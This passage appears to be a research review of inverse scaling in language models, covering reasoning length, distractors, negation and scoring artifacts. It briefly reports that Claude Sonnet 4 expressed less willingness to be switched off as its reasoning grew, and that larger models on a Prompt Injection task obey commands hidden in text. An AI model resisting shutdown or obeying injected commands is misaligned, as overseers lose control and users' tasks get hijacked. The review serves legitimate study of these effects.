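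The researchers tested nine reasoning models from 2025 and varied the length of reasoning in two main ways. In the first, which I'll call set budgets, the prompt gave a number of thinking tokens and the instruction "YOU MUST USE ALL OF YOUR THINKING TOKENS". (OpenAI's models had low, medium and high settings instead.) The researchers then averaged the scores of all the answers under each budget. In the second, the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking without mentioning length. They collected five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy across the ranks.

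In the results below, a trend counts as rising or falling only if the confidence intervals didn't overlap and either accuracy changed by more than 2 percentage points or the error in grades changed by more than 0.05. Models not in the table had flat or noisy trends.

| Task | Set budgets | Length chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading Math | Fell: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4. Rose: o4-mini, Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B | Fell: all except o3-mini and o3 |
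| Misleading Python | Fell: the three Claude models. Rose: o3-mini, o4-mini, o3 | Fell: Sonnet 4, Opus 4 |
| Grades Regression, no examples | Fell: Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1. Rose: Qwen3-32B | Fell: Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini |
| Zebra Puzzles | Rose: the three Claude models, o3-mini | Fell: all nine |

(For DeepSeek R1 on Zebra Puzzles with set budgets, Gema and colleagues describe a pronounced decline in one place and a flat or noisy trend in another. The table follows the second description, which matches their own summary table.)

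Claude Opus 4's score on Misleading Math fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer, and its score on Misleading Python fell to about 80%. DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% to 30% on Misleading Math with five distractors, but only when the length of its reasoning was left to the model. OpenAI's models improved with longer reasoning on Misleading Python, but still scored lower than Opus 4 did after its decline.

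The written reasoning gives some idea of how these errors happen. In one question, the prompt says that the model has a board game and a video game, that there is a 13% chance they are imported, and that a friend thinks the total is probably even. Without extended reasoning, Opus 4 answered 2. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, its reasoning included 2 as a possible answer several times but kept returning to the percentages, and it answered 26 (13 times 2).

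Familiar wording also misled the models. Gema and colleagues wrote simple questions that resemble famous paradoxes. One describes a room where two people probably share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The models often recognised the paradox and applied its complicated solution. With set reasoning budgets, o3 did better when the question contained more distractors, and the researchers attribute this to the paradox becoming harder to recognise.

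In its shortest answers to Zebra Puzzles, the model worked through the clues in order, while in its longest answers it tried many arrangements and went back over deductions it had already made.

Longer reasoning also changed answers to some questions that have no right answer. On questions about being switched off, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that expressed willingness fell from 60% to 47% as the reasoning budget grew. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at about 71% for DeepSeek R1. Trends on the other safety-related question sets were mostly flat or noisy.

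### Whether examples repaired the grades task

On Grades Regression, solved examples largely removed the decline. The best predictor of a student's grade in this dataset is hours spent studying, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer without examples, its predictions followed study hours less closely and gave more weight to sleep and stress.

One student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and reported 9 hours of physical activity. The student's real grade was 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with a budget of 16,384, because it inferred that exhaustion would lower the grade.

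Gema and colleagues then put 8 or 16 other students in the prompt, each with their habits and real grade. All nine models made smaller errors with these examples. For eight of the nine, the error also stopped growing with length, changing by less than 0.05 of a grade point. The exception was o3-mini, which still got worse with longer reasoning. (The researchers plot the errors in graphs and do not list them.)

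The models seem to have used the examples as reference points. For a student with a real grade of 8.98, Opus 4 found an example student with almost the same habits and predicted 8.7 without reasoning and 8.9 with a long reasoning budget. So the examples fixed the task by supplying data that the question alone lacked, much as the worked demonstrations gave PaLM a method.

Whether this works depends on which examples the model gets. In an altered dataset, students who studied more had higher grades overall but lower grades within each group. The average error was 0.2 to 0.25 when the examples came from the same group as the test student, 0.5 to 0.65 when they came from mixed groups, and 1.2 to 1.5 when they came from a different group. In all three cases, the error neither rose nor fell as the length of reasoning increased from 100 to 20,000 tokens, so longer reasoning didn't correct for unsuitable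 examples.

### Does the length cause the errors?

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* suggested another explanation. A model that gets confused on an attempt may write more and be more likely to answer wrongly. Longer answers would then be wrong more often even if the extra writing did no harm.

This objection is strong against the results where the model chose its own length. Ranking five answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but not for how badly one attempt went. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post about different research, makes the related point that on many questions, short plausible arguments can support fewer of the possible answers than long ones can, so a difference between short and long reasoning on the same question may come from the question and not from the model.

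The objection is weaker against the results with set budgets. The researchers set each budget and averaged all the answers given under it, so a confused attempt counts towards that budget's score however long it gets. The Claude models' declines on the two counting tasks are therefore good evidence that asking for more reasoning made the models perform worse.

The pattern was different on Zebra Puzzles. When the models chose how long to reason, accuracy fell with longer reasoning for all nine, but when the researchers set the length, it rose for four. Gema and colleagues think a set budget may discourage aimless exploration, but confusion on individual attempts would produce the same pattern. The researchers also estimate that the puzzles need about 100 tokens of reasoning per grid cell, or 6,400 for the largest grids.

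Even with set budgets, the instruction to use every token may itself have had an effect, for example by suggesting that an easy question must be hard. A third version of the prompt set a budget but told the model that it didn't have to use all of the tokens. The Claude models' accuracy still declined on Misleading Math, though for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 this happened only with several distractors. Opus 4's decline on Misleading Python became smaller. The forceful wording therefore explains at most part of the decline.

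### Distractors in images

*Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (Bae, Ok and colleagues, 2025) tests whether distracting objects in a picture have the same effect as distracting sentences. It uses four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two kinds of question: identifying the main object in a photograph and solving a mathematics problem with a diagram. Saxena and colleagues cite the paper under its original title, *Do reasoning vision-language models inversely scale in test-time compute?*

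The researchers added one to four objects to each picture, such as a birdcage in a photograph of a car, without changing the correct answer. Each added object lowered accuracy on the photographs, but the models didn't reason for noticeably longer. On the mathematics problems, the first object caused most of the drop in accuracy. Words written inside the picture had much the same effect as objects. But irrelevant sentences in the question made the models reason for longer, and accuracy fell as the reasoning got longer. This last result agrees with what Gema and colleagues found for text in different models.

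With photographs, the content of the reasoning predicted errors better than its length did. Bae and colleagues counted the visual details that one model, Qwen3-VL, mentioned and calculated the share that belonged to the added objects. Accuracy was above 97% when the share was below 20%, and close to zero when it was above 50%. Accuracy rose when the researchers stopped the model from using those details while it wrote its final answer, which suggests that the details contributed to the wrong answers.

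If so, a prompt that directs the model to the right object should help. Telling the model to identify the main object first and reason only from its features raised accuracy slightly, by 0.5 to 1.2 points. A similar instruction added 1.8 to 4.0 points on Waterbirds, an older set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds.

Bae and colleagues couldn't control the length of reasoning through the prompt, so they too ranked five answers by length. The objection about confused attempts therefore applies to their curves as well. The unedited photographs also had a much lower resolution than the edited ones, which complicates the comparison between no added object and one, but not between one and four.

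### Limiting how much large models write

If larger models write more than smaller ones and the extra writing leads to errors, a limit on length should help the larger models most. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports such an effect. Hakim tested 31 models, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with at least 70 billion, with an average lead of 28.4 points.

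Hakim then gave those 115 problems to three small and four large models under three prompts. The unrestricted prompt set no length limit. In the brief prompt, Hakim asked for arithmetic solutions in under 50 words, reading comprehension answers in at most 10 words, and multiple-choice answers as a letter plus one sentence. In the direct prompt, Hakim asked for the answer alone.

| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Lead of small models |
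|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 |
| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 |
| Direct | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 |

The brief prompt narrowed the gap because the large models improved by 26 points. The direct prompt narrowed it further, but only because the small models lost more accuracy than the large ones. The effect varied a lot between benchmarks. In the next table, a minus sign means the large models were ahead.

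| Benchmark | Problems | Lead of small models, unrestricted | Lead of small models, brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science, multiple choice) | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge, multiple choice) | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science, multiple choice) | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |

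The order of the two groups reversed on GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, but those results come from 13 and 11 problems, respectively. A 7.7-point lead on 13 problems is a difference of one problem. Hakim also chose all 115 problems based on their outcomes, so the gap would probably narrow somewhat under any new prompt.

The paper is a preprint by a single author, and its descriptions of the models conflict. Two of the four "large" models have 32 and 67 billion parameters, below Hakim's own threshold of 70 billion. The main text and the appendix name different small models. Hakim counts 11 models with at least 70 billion parameters, but the full list contains only four. Hakim also says the large models in this experiment were chosen partly for their stronger tendency to overthink, so the reduction in the gap is an upper estimate.

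#### Is verbosity the cause?

Hakim concludes that large models fail on these problems because they elaborate too much. The measurements only partly support this. On the 115 problems, large models wrote 202 tokens on average and small ones 127, but the large models' answers contained slightly fewer explicit reasoning steps (9.1 compared with 10.5). Hakim attributes this to large models reasoning at length without marking the steps. But the extra tokens may have little to do with reasoning. For example, they may restate the question or add remarks after the answer.

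The prompts differ in more than length. For multiple choice, the unrestricted prompt contains only the question and the word "Answer:", while the brief prompt asks for a letter. The scoring program marks a response as wrong if it can't find a letter. A large model that answered correctly in a paragraph could therefore be marked wrong with the unrestricted prompt and right with the brief one, without reasoning any better.

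This would explain the differences between benchmarks rather well. The gap shrank most on the three multiple-choice benchmarks, where only the brief prompt asks for a letter. It didn't shrink on BoolQ, where even the unrestricted prompt asks for only "Yes" or "No". Hakim's explanation for BoolQ is that elaboration helps when a model has to combine several sentences of a passage.

GSM8K has no answer letters, but long solutions may cause scoring problems there too. The scoring program looks for phrases such as "answer is" or for a number after an equals sign, and a long solution has many equals signs. Responses also stop at 512 tokens, so a very long solution could end before the answer.

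Hakim checked 200 randomly chosen responses and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. But that sample covers ordinary responses, and scoring errors would be more common on problems picked because large models scored badly. Hakim didn't test a prompt that asked for a letter without limiting the length, which would have shown whether scores rose because the models wrote less or because the program misread fewer answers. The experiment therefore shows that a short instruction can greatly raise large models' scores on these problems, but not that writing less raised them.

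### When more reasoning helps and when it hurts

Saxena and colleagues found that asking for reasoning moved comparisons in favour of the larger vision-language models, whereas Hakim found that asking for less reasoning favoured the larger language models. These results are compatible because Saxena's team began with models that had to answer at once, and Hakim began with models that had no limit on length. Performance that peaks at some middle length would fit both results. Gema and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Wu and colleagues that such a peak exists, and the large models in Hakim's experiment did best with the brief prompt, which allowed some reasoning but not much.

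The reasoning length at which accuracy peaks seems to depend mainly on whether the model's quick answer is already right. More reasoning tends to help when the quick answer is usually wrong or the question needs many steps, most clearly in competition mathematics. On Resisting Correction, a Prize task that involves copying a flawed sentence, all three models that Gema and colleagues tested improved as they reasoned for longer. Claude Sonnet 4 also improved on two other Prize tasks, Redefine and Pattern Match Suppression.

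When a model's quick answer is already right, more reasoning can't improve it, and whether it makes the answer worse seems to depend on the rest of the prompt. Gema and colleagues inserted remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment into the same fruit-counting questions, and accuracy stayed almost perfect at every reasoning length, dropping by about 2 points at most. When they inserted probabilities or code, which look relevant to a calculation, the Claude models' accuracy fell by much more. Longer reasoning also hurt performance when the model had to guess how much each fact mattered and had no data to check its guess against, as in the grades task without examples.

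It is less clear whether larger models are more easily misled in this way. Gema and colleagues suggest that they may be, because DeepSeek R1 declined more steeply on Misleading Math than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. But R1 comes from a different developer, and the researchers ran a version compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Comparing models of different sizes from one family, with the same fixed reasoning budgets, would give much better evidence.

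## Why the direction depends on the prompt

Hints, solved examples and written reasoning can raise a large model's score while leaving a small model's score unchanged or lowering it. A common explanation is that a task with inverse scaling contains two tasks, an easy one and the intended one, and that models become able to do the easy one first. A good prompt lets smaller models do the intended task than could do it without the prompt.

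### Two tasks in one question

One NeQA question asks what a beagle is not a type of, with the options "dog" and "pigeon". The intended task is to answer the negated question, and the distractor task is to recall what a beagle is. McKenzie and colleagues use this question to describe how a score could change as models grow:

- A small model can do neither task. It can't handle the question format, so it guesses and scores about 50%.
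- A mid-sized model knows that a beagle is a dog but does not take account of the "not". It confidently chooses "dog", and its score falls below 50%.
- A large model knows the fact and handles the negation, so it chooses "pigeon" and the score rises again.

If a family's largest model is still mid-sized in this sense, the experimenter sees only the fall. Wei and colleagues give the same explanation for PaLM's U-shaped trends and suggest a distractor for each of the eleven Prize tasks. Three of them are:

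| Task | Distractor task | Intended task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sig Figs | Round to a number of decimal places | Round to a number of significant figures | Asked for 2 significant digits of 93786.33378597, the model gives 93786.33 instead of 94000 |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the option that resembles the story | Choose the option that helps to explain it | The model chooses the fact that Eric had all his ingredients |
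| Hindsight Neglect | See how the bet turned out | Work out the bet's expected value | The model approves of a bet with a 94% chance of losing because it happened to pay off |

Under this explanation, a prompt can help a model switch from the distractor task to the intended one. A demonstration with the right answer is evidence against the distractor task, because the two tasks have different answers, and written reasoning shows how to do the intended task. This help may be enough for a mid-sized model to switch, in which case scores start to rise at a smaller model size. If that size is below the smallest model tested, the results show no fall. A model that can do neither task gains little from the same help.

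Zhang and colleagues describe the trend on NeQA as a single U-shaped curve. A stronger prompt or model family shifts the observed results from the left side of the curve, where performance falls as models grow, to the right side, where it rises.

Wei and colleagues call their explanation "speculative" and did not test it. They note that measuring the distractor task alone would be an imperfect test, because the two tasks may affect each other. On NeQA, for example, the knowledge that a beagle is a dog leads to the wrong answer but is also a step towards the right one.

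### A formula for NeQA

NeQA allows a closer test because removing the "not" from its questions leaves only the distractor task. Zhang and colleagues call the accuracy on these original questions $t_1$. Let $s$ be the probability that a model detects the negation and switches to the other option.

A model can then get a NeQA question right in two ways. It can know the original answer and switch away from it, or it can get the original answer wrong and fail to switch, so that two mistakes cancel out. If switching doesn't depend on whether the model knows the answer, its accuracy on NeQA is

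$$t = t_1 s + (1-t_1)(1-s)$$

The same formula can be written as

$$2t-1 = (2t_1-1)(2s-1)$$

The left side is positive when the score is above 50%, the level expected from guessing, and negative when it is below. A model that can correctly answer more than half of the original questions therefore scores above 50% only if $s$ is above one half. As that share grows, the score moves further above 50% if $s$ is above one half and further below 50% if $s$ is below one half.

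To find the slope of the trend, differentiate with respect to model scale, writing a prime for the rate of change:

$$t' = t_1'(2s-1) + s'(2t_1-1)$$

When $s$ is below one half, the first term is negative, so learning more facts lowers accuracy. The second term is positive if larger models also switch more often. Accuracy therefore falls while $s$ is below one half and hardly growing. Accuracy starts to rise when the gain from switching outweighs the loss from knowing more, which can happen before $s$ reaches one half.

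In this invented example, four models of increasing size answer 55%, 65%, 75% and 85% of the original questions correctly. Only the prompt differs between the rows.

| Prompt | $s$, smallest to largest model | Accuracy on negated questions (%) | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0, 0, 0, 0.1 | 45, 35, 25, 22 | Inverse |
| Medium | 0, 0, 0.3, 0.8 | 45, 35, 40, 71 | U-shaped |
| Strong | 0.6, 0.8, 0.95, 1 | 51, 59, 73, 85 | Positive |

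For the largest model under the weak prompt, the score is $0.85 \times 0.1 + 0.15 \times 0.9 = 0.22$. This model is the only one in its row that ever switches, but it has the lowest score because it has also learned the most facts.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar simulation in which $t_1$ rises linearly and $s$ follows an S-shaped curve, and the result was U-shaped. They say the formula is meant to explain the shapes of trends, not to predict exact scores.

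### The formula and the measured scores

Zhang and colleagues estimated $s$ by giving models pairs of sentences, such as "Child wants love" and "Child does not want love", and asking whether the two were the same or different. They set $s = 2t_2 - 1$, where $t_2$ is the accuracy on this test, so $s$ is zero for a model that guesses and one for a model that is always right.

They also ran the test with a stronger prompt, which added the sentence "Negated sentences are different from original sentences." The table's rows with a hint use those results. All scores are percentages, and the predictions come from putting the measured $t_1$ and $s$ into the formula.

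| Model and prompt | Original questions ($t_1$) | Same-or-different test ($t_2$) | $s$ | Predicted NeQA score | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, zero-shot | 76 | 53 | 0.06 | 27 | 33 |
| GPT-3 175B, hint | 76 | 83 | 0.66 | 58 | 51 |
| text-davinci-001, zero-shot | 88 | 51 | 0.02 | 14 | 31 |
| text-davinci-001, hint | 88 | 94 | 0.88 | 79 | 49 |
| text-davinci-002, zero-shot | 94 | 95 | 0.90 | 85 | 56 |
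| text-davinci-002, hint | 94 | 100 | 1.00 | 94 | 88 |
| text-davinci-003, zero-shot | 95 | 99 | 0.98 | 93 | 71 |
| text-davinci-003, hint | 95 | 99 | 0.98 | 93 | 86 |

The formula works well for GPT-3. It predicts a falling trend without the hint and a U-shaped trend with it. All eight predictions (four model sizes with two prompts each) are within about 7 points of the observed scores. With 100 questions, sampling error alone could produce misses of that size.

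One of those eight needs an adjustment because the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored only 22% on the same-or-different test, which makes $s$ negative, and a probability can't be negative. Setting $s$ to zero gives a prediction of 39%, close to the observed 36%.

For the text-davinci models, the formula correctly predicts the direction of most changes, but several of its predicted scores are far off. It overestimates text-davinci-002's score without the hint by 29 points and text-davinci-001's score with the hint by 30.

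A link between knowing an answer and switching away from it could not produce an error that large. Text-davinci-002 gets 6% of the original questions wrong, and by this estimate of $s$ it fails to switch on 10%. Even if the wrong answers and the failures to switch never fell on the same question, it would score 84% on NeQA. It scored 56%, so it must have switched much less often than the same-or-different test implies. Solving the formula for $s$ with the actual score gives about 0.57 instead of 0.90.

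The test therefore seems to measure whether a model can recognise a negation, which is easier than using the negation to choose an answer. It may not measure recognition well either. In the published example, the two sentences are an original and its negation, so the right answer is "different". If all the pairs are like this, a model could do well just by preferring that word, and the added sentence in the stronger prompt would encourage that preference. Unlike the hint on NeQA, that sentence also contains no instructions for choosing an answer.

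The error can also go the other way. Text-davinci-001 barely beat guessing on the test without the added sentence, but its NeQA score of 31% implies that it switched its answer on about a quarter of the questions.

Plain demonstrations that convey only the question format would raise $t_1$ and leave $s$ low, which fits the drop in some NeQA scores. By the formula, text-davinci-001 could score only 9% with plain demonstrations if it knew at least 91% of the original answers and almost never switched. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that a model that learns only the format answers as it would without demonstrations, but then its score would not change.

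### Registering a negation without acting on it

Studies of the calculations inside newer models have found a similar gap. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and the same words with "not" added. For each pair, they recorded how strongly a model preferred each of two candidate answers.

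The six open models were right on 92% to 97% of the plain prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Adding the negation shifted the models towards the correct answer in 95% to 98% of pairs, but the shift was often too small to change the answer.

The cause seems to be competition between parts of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, early layers carry information about the "not" to the phrase it negates. Middle layers then pass on a meaning for the whole phrase, so "not gas" makes words such as "solid" more likely. But some later layers favour words associated with the negated phrase despite the "not", such as "frog" after "not an amphibian".

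To test this, the researchers blocked attention to most of the prompt in the later layers. (Attention is the part of a model that moves information between word positions.) Accuracy on the negated prompts rose in all six models, for example from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. These gains are slightly inflated because the researchers report the best result from any starting layer, but they are still good evidence that a model can process a negation correctly and then lose the result.

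Zhou and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 at different points in its training. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply at first, then rose and levelled off. This resembles the U shape in the competing-tasks explanation, except that it appears over the course of training rather than across model sizes. However, the model's preferences already responded to negation early in training, so accuracy can't have fallen because the model failed to register the "not".

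Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, looked at models' own answers instead of a choice between two options. They wrote negated versions of questions from six benchmarks and counted how often a model that had answered the original correctly gave a different answer to the negated version. For example, a model that answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Spain should name something else when asked what is not the capital.

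Eight recent models repeated their original answers in 37% to 71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer only 48% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 only 60%, so the problem extends beyond the older models in the Prize experiments.

The rate of changed answers measures switching more directly than the same-or-different test does. In the Gemma 3 family, this rate rose with model size, from 39% at 4 billion parameters to 47% at 12 billion and 63% at 27 billion. On PhantomWiki, one of the six benchmarks, it fell from 66% to 50% before rising to 70%.

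Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. This is evidence against the formula's assumption that switching doesn't depend on whether the model answers the original question correctly. If a model switches mostly on questions whose original versions it gets wrong, its NeQA score will be lower than the formula predicts.

The models reacted to the negation even when they failed, as in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues. One attention component in Gemma 3 12B helps retrieve the original answer. When the model changed its answer, a negation reduced that component's attention to the relevant words from 36% to 9%. When the model repeated its answer, attention still fell, but only from 38% to 17%.

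Zhou and colleagues think models find a new answer mainly by constructing a meaning for the negated phrase, while Yoon and colleagues think models do so by suppressing the original answer and promoting a favoured alternative of the same type. Under either view, a negation has to overcome support for the original answer.

This suggests a small change to the explanation of competing tasks. Suppose a model supports the original answer with a strength of 3 and corrects for the negation with a strength of 2. It registers the "not" but still gives the original answer. A hint that raised the correction to 4 would change the answer without teaching the model anything new about negation. As with the flipped labels in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, the trend could change direction even if both strengths grew smoothly with model size.

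Zhang and colleagues instead describe an "emergent transition point" at which models begin to understand negation. Four sizes of GPT-3 are too few to tell a sudden change in understanding from a gradual change in the balance. Both teams also studied negation by intervening inside the models rather than by adding hints to the prompts, so there is no direct evidence yet that hints work by strengthening the correction.

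### Training that changes the trend

Measurements of existing models can show whether the explanation fits, but changing how well a model handles negation is a better test of whether that ability determines the trend. Zhang and colleagues did this by fine-tuning GPT-2 models of different sizes on film reviews.

Each review ended with an added sentence. For a favourable review, this was usually "This does suggest it is good", but a small share of the reviews had a negated sentence beginning "This does not suggest it is". After training, each model had to complete both kinds of sentence for a review. A model that used the tone of a favourable review but ignored the "not" would write "good" in both cases.

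Accuracy on the plain sentences always rose with model size. Accuracy on the negated sentences depended on how many of them the model had seen:

- With one pass through the training data, the trend was inverse when 1 sentence in 10,000 was negated, U-shaped when 1 in 1,000 was, and positive when 1 in 100 was.
- With three passes, the trend at 1 in 10,000 changed from inverse to U-shaped, and the trend at 1 in 1,000 changed from U-shaped to positive.

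Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happens because training reduces the average error. Rare negated sentences contribute little to the average, so the model learns the common sentences first and only later improves on the rare ones.

This is the clearest evidence that training on negation can move the turning point, because the test stayed the same while the training changed. It is less informative about prompts, which don't change what a model has learned. The result for three passes is harder to interpret than the result for more negated sentences, because extra passes also train the model more on the plain sentences.

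Yoon and colleagues changed a model's response to negation more directly, by training Gemma 3 12B to make a larger correction when it was more confident in the original answer. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97% on the benchmark they used for training, and from 47% to 85% on the other five. Accuracy on the original questions barely changed in either case, so training can improve a model's response to negation without changing its knowledge.

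They did not compare models of different sizes after this training, so the experiment can't show whether the training would reverse a scaling trend. The experiment does support the formula's separation of knowledge from switching.

### Tasks that fit less well

If small models could do neither task, they should score about 50% on a two-option question. The smallest PaLM model scored within 10 points of 50% on only five of the ten Prize tasks scored by accuracy. It scored 71.5% on Redefine and 92.6% on Resisting Correction, so it was already doing the intended task much of the time.

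McKenzie and colleagues class both of these as strong-prior tasks. Copying a misspelled sentence is easy even for small models, but larger models assign a higher probability to the correct spelling, which is the wrong answer here. Scores can therefore fall as models get larger.

It is less clear that scores on these tasks should recover in larger models. McKenzie and colleagues think such models might learn when to prioritise the prompt, but might also rely more on what they learned in training. GPT-4 scored lower on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model. On Resisting Correction, the decline was steeper in Anthropic's models trained on human preferences and in an OpenAI series fine-tuned on highly rated answers, although one might expect such training to favour the intended task.

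Even so, the prompt can affect which answer a model gives. On Resisting Correction, adding one more solved example to the prompt raised the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's score from 72.8% to 90.9% and the largest model's from 82.7% to 98.4%. The idea that answers compete fits this result better than the idea that small models can do neither task.

The explanation is even weaker for Modus Tollens, on which most models score close to either 100% or 0%. Every right answer is "Yes", so a model that tends to answer "No" to this kind of question would score 0% without making the logical error that the explanation depends on.

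On Prompt Injection, the intended task is to repeat or capitalise a sentence, which is easier than the unintended task of obeying a command hidden in it. Small models can't reliably do the intended task. By about $10^{21}$ training operations, models can, and their loss falls. Larger models then begin to obey the hidden command, and their loss rises again, so performance follows an inverted U. When two tasks compete, performance recovers in larger models only if they master the intended task last.

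### Easy and hard questions

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for changes of direction within a single benchmark. They tested 56 models and sorted the questions of each benchmark by difficulty. For MMLU, this gave ten groups from a total of 14,042 questions. Their score depends on the probability $p$ that a model gives the right answer out of the listed options:

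$$-(1-p)^2$$

It is 0 when the model is certain of the right answer and −1 when it rules that answer out.

As training compute grew, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. The opposite trends roughly cancelled out at first, so overall performance stayed flat. It then improved sharply at about the point where performance on the easiest questions began to rise again. Wu and Lo suggest that this pattern explains why some abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models.

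One proposed explanation for the hard questions is that they contain a distractor task. An example from MMLU asks where, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat "doesn't flow from". Small models gave the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of 18%. They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the negation. But they also gave 29% to "cold to hot ever", so overlooking the "doesn't" explains only part of their error.

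Wu and Lo propose a different cause for the easy questions, called double descent. In some machine-learning experiments, error on new data falls as models grow, rises as they begin to overfit their training data, and falls again when they become much larger. This could produce a temporary decline in performance without any distractor. Their only evidence is that the curves have a similar shape, and they did not test whether the mid-sized language models were overfitting.

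The early fall on hard questions and the early rise on easy ones also come partly from how the questions were sorted by difficulty. A question counted as hard if models below the point of sharp improvement scored badly on it. The smallest models probably spread their probabilities fairly evenly over the options, so a question could end up in the hardest group only if somewhat larger models did worse on it than the smallest ones. The later rise on easy questions is better evidence of a real change, because the sorting didn't use scores from models above the point of sharp improvement.

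If questions differ in this way, a task has many turning points, and a prompt may move some more than others. The largest GPT-3 model scored 51% on NeQA with the hint. It might have guessed on every question, or answered half of them reliably and still missed the negation in the rest.

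## When scoring or selection changes the apparent direction

A trend can change direction on a graph even though no model has become better or worse at the intended task. The cause may be the scoring rule, a test that rewards giving the same answer every time, too few questions, the way researchers chose their cases, or differences in training between the models. The published scores are detailed enough to estimate how much several of the reversals depend on these factors.

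### A new prompt with a new scoring rule

Option-probability scoring always yields an answer, but under exact match a response earns nothing if the scoring program can't find an answer in it. If $f$ is the share of responses with a readable answer and $a$ is the share of those that are right, the score is

$$f \times a$$

A small model with $f=0.1$ and $a=0.5$ scores 5%, although its choices are no worse than guesses.

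Wei and colleagues added reasoning to the fixed example and switched to exact-match scoring at the same time. With both changes, the 1-billion-parameter PaLM's score fell from 55.1% to 4.5% on Memo Trap and from 96.1% to 0.8% on Resisting Correction. These two tasks account for 78% of the points it lost across the ten tasks. It lost an average of 5 points on the other eight.

The researchers attribute the low scores to the small model's limited capacity for CoT. That may be right, but copying a sentence takes no reasoning, and the small model could already do it. On Resisting Correction, scores rise by about 97 points from the smallest model to the largest with CoT, compared with 2 points with the plain example.

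To see where a reversal comes from, I subtract the change in the smallest model's score from the change in the largest model's, and call the difference the tilt. The table shows the tilt for PaLM when reasoning was added to the fixed example.

| Task | Change at 1B | Change at 540B | Tilt | Share of tilt from the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 0.0 | +27.3 | 27.3 | 100% |
| Into the Unknown | −4.8 | +35.9 | 40.7 | 88% |
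| Memo Trap | −50.6 | +16.6 | 67.2 | 25% |
| Redefine | −21.5 | +6.1 | 27.6 | 22% |
| Resisting Correction | −95.3 | about 0 | about 95 | about 0% |

The trends on NeQA and Redefine are both labeled "positive", and their slopes change by almost the same amount. But on NeQA the largest model improved, while on Redefine the smallest model got worse.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the scoring rule for CoT, but the smallest GPT-3, Cohere and Jurassic-1 models still scored 47% to 49% with it. If many of their answers had been unreadable, those scores would have been far lower, so the new rule probably explains little of the reversal on NeQA.

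The best check is to score both prompts by the same rule. An experimenter can let the model write its reasoning, add "So the answer is", and then compare the probabilities of the listed options. An easier check is to report $f$, the fraction of readable responses, for each model and score unreadable responses as random guesses. With $k$ options and accuracy $a$ on the readable responses, the score becomes $fa + (1-f)/k$.

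Experimenters should also check that the prompt had its intended effect. When Saxena and colleagues prompted InternVL models to reason step by step on AI2D, a benchmark of questions about diagrams, the models still answered 98% to 99% of the questions with a single letter. AI2D's own prompt includes an instruction to answer with the letter, so the scores labeled "CoT" (chain of thought) come almost all from direct answers.

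A faulty answer key can also create inverse scaling. Saxena's team had GPT-5.4 review 1,300 questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, and it classed 97.4% as genuine errors by the larger model. Three of the researchers then reviewed 127 of these questions and judged, by majority vote, that 15.7% were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key. The team had picked extra suspicious-looking questions for this sample, so the share among all 1,300 is probably lower.

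### Metrics and apparent jumps

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many sudden gains in ability come from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability $p$. Exact match gives credit only if all ten are right, which happens with probability $p^{10}$. A steady improvement in $p$ then looks like a jump in the score, which goes from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 82% as $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.98.

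A metric with partial credit, such as the number of wrong tokens, would show the steady improvement. A much larger test would too, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will usually get none of 100 questions right.

This argument is about the steepness of a trend more than its direction. Because $p^{10}$ rises whenever $p$ does, exact match can't by itself turn a decline on a question into an improvement. But averaging over questions can. Suppose a test has two questions with two options each:

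| | Probability of the right option, question 1 | Question 2 | Accuracy | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.55 | 0.55 | 100% | 0.55 |
| Larger model | 0.45 | 0.95 | 50% | 0.70 |

Accuracy and probability are both valid metrics, but they show opposite trends here. The larger model makes more mistakes, so the trend in accuracy is inverse, even though the model gives the right answers more probability on average.

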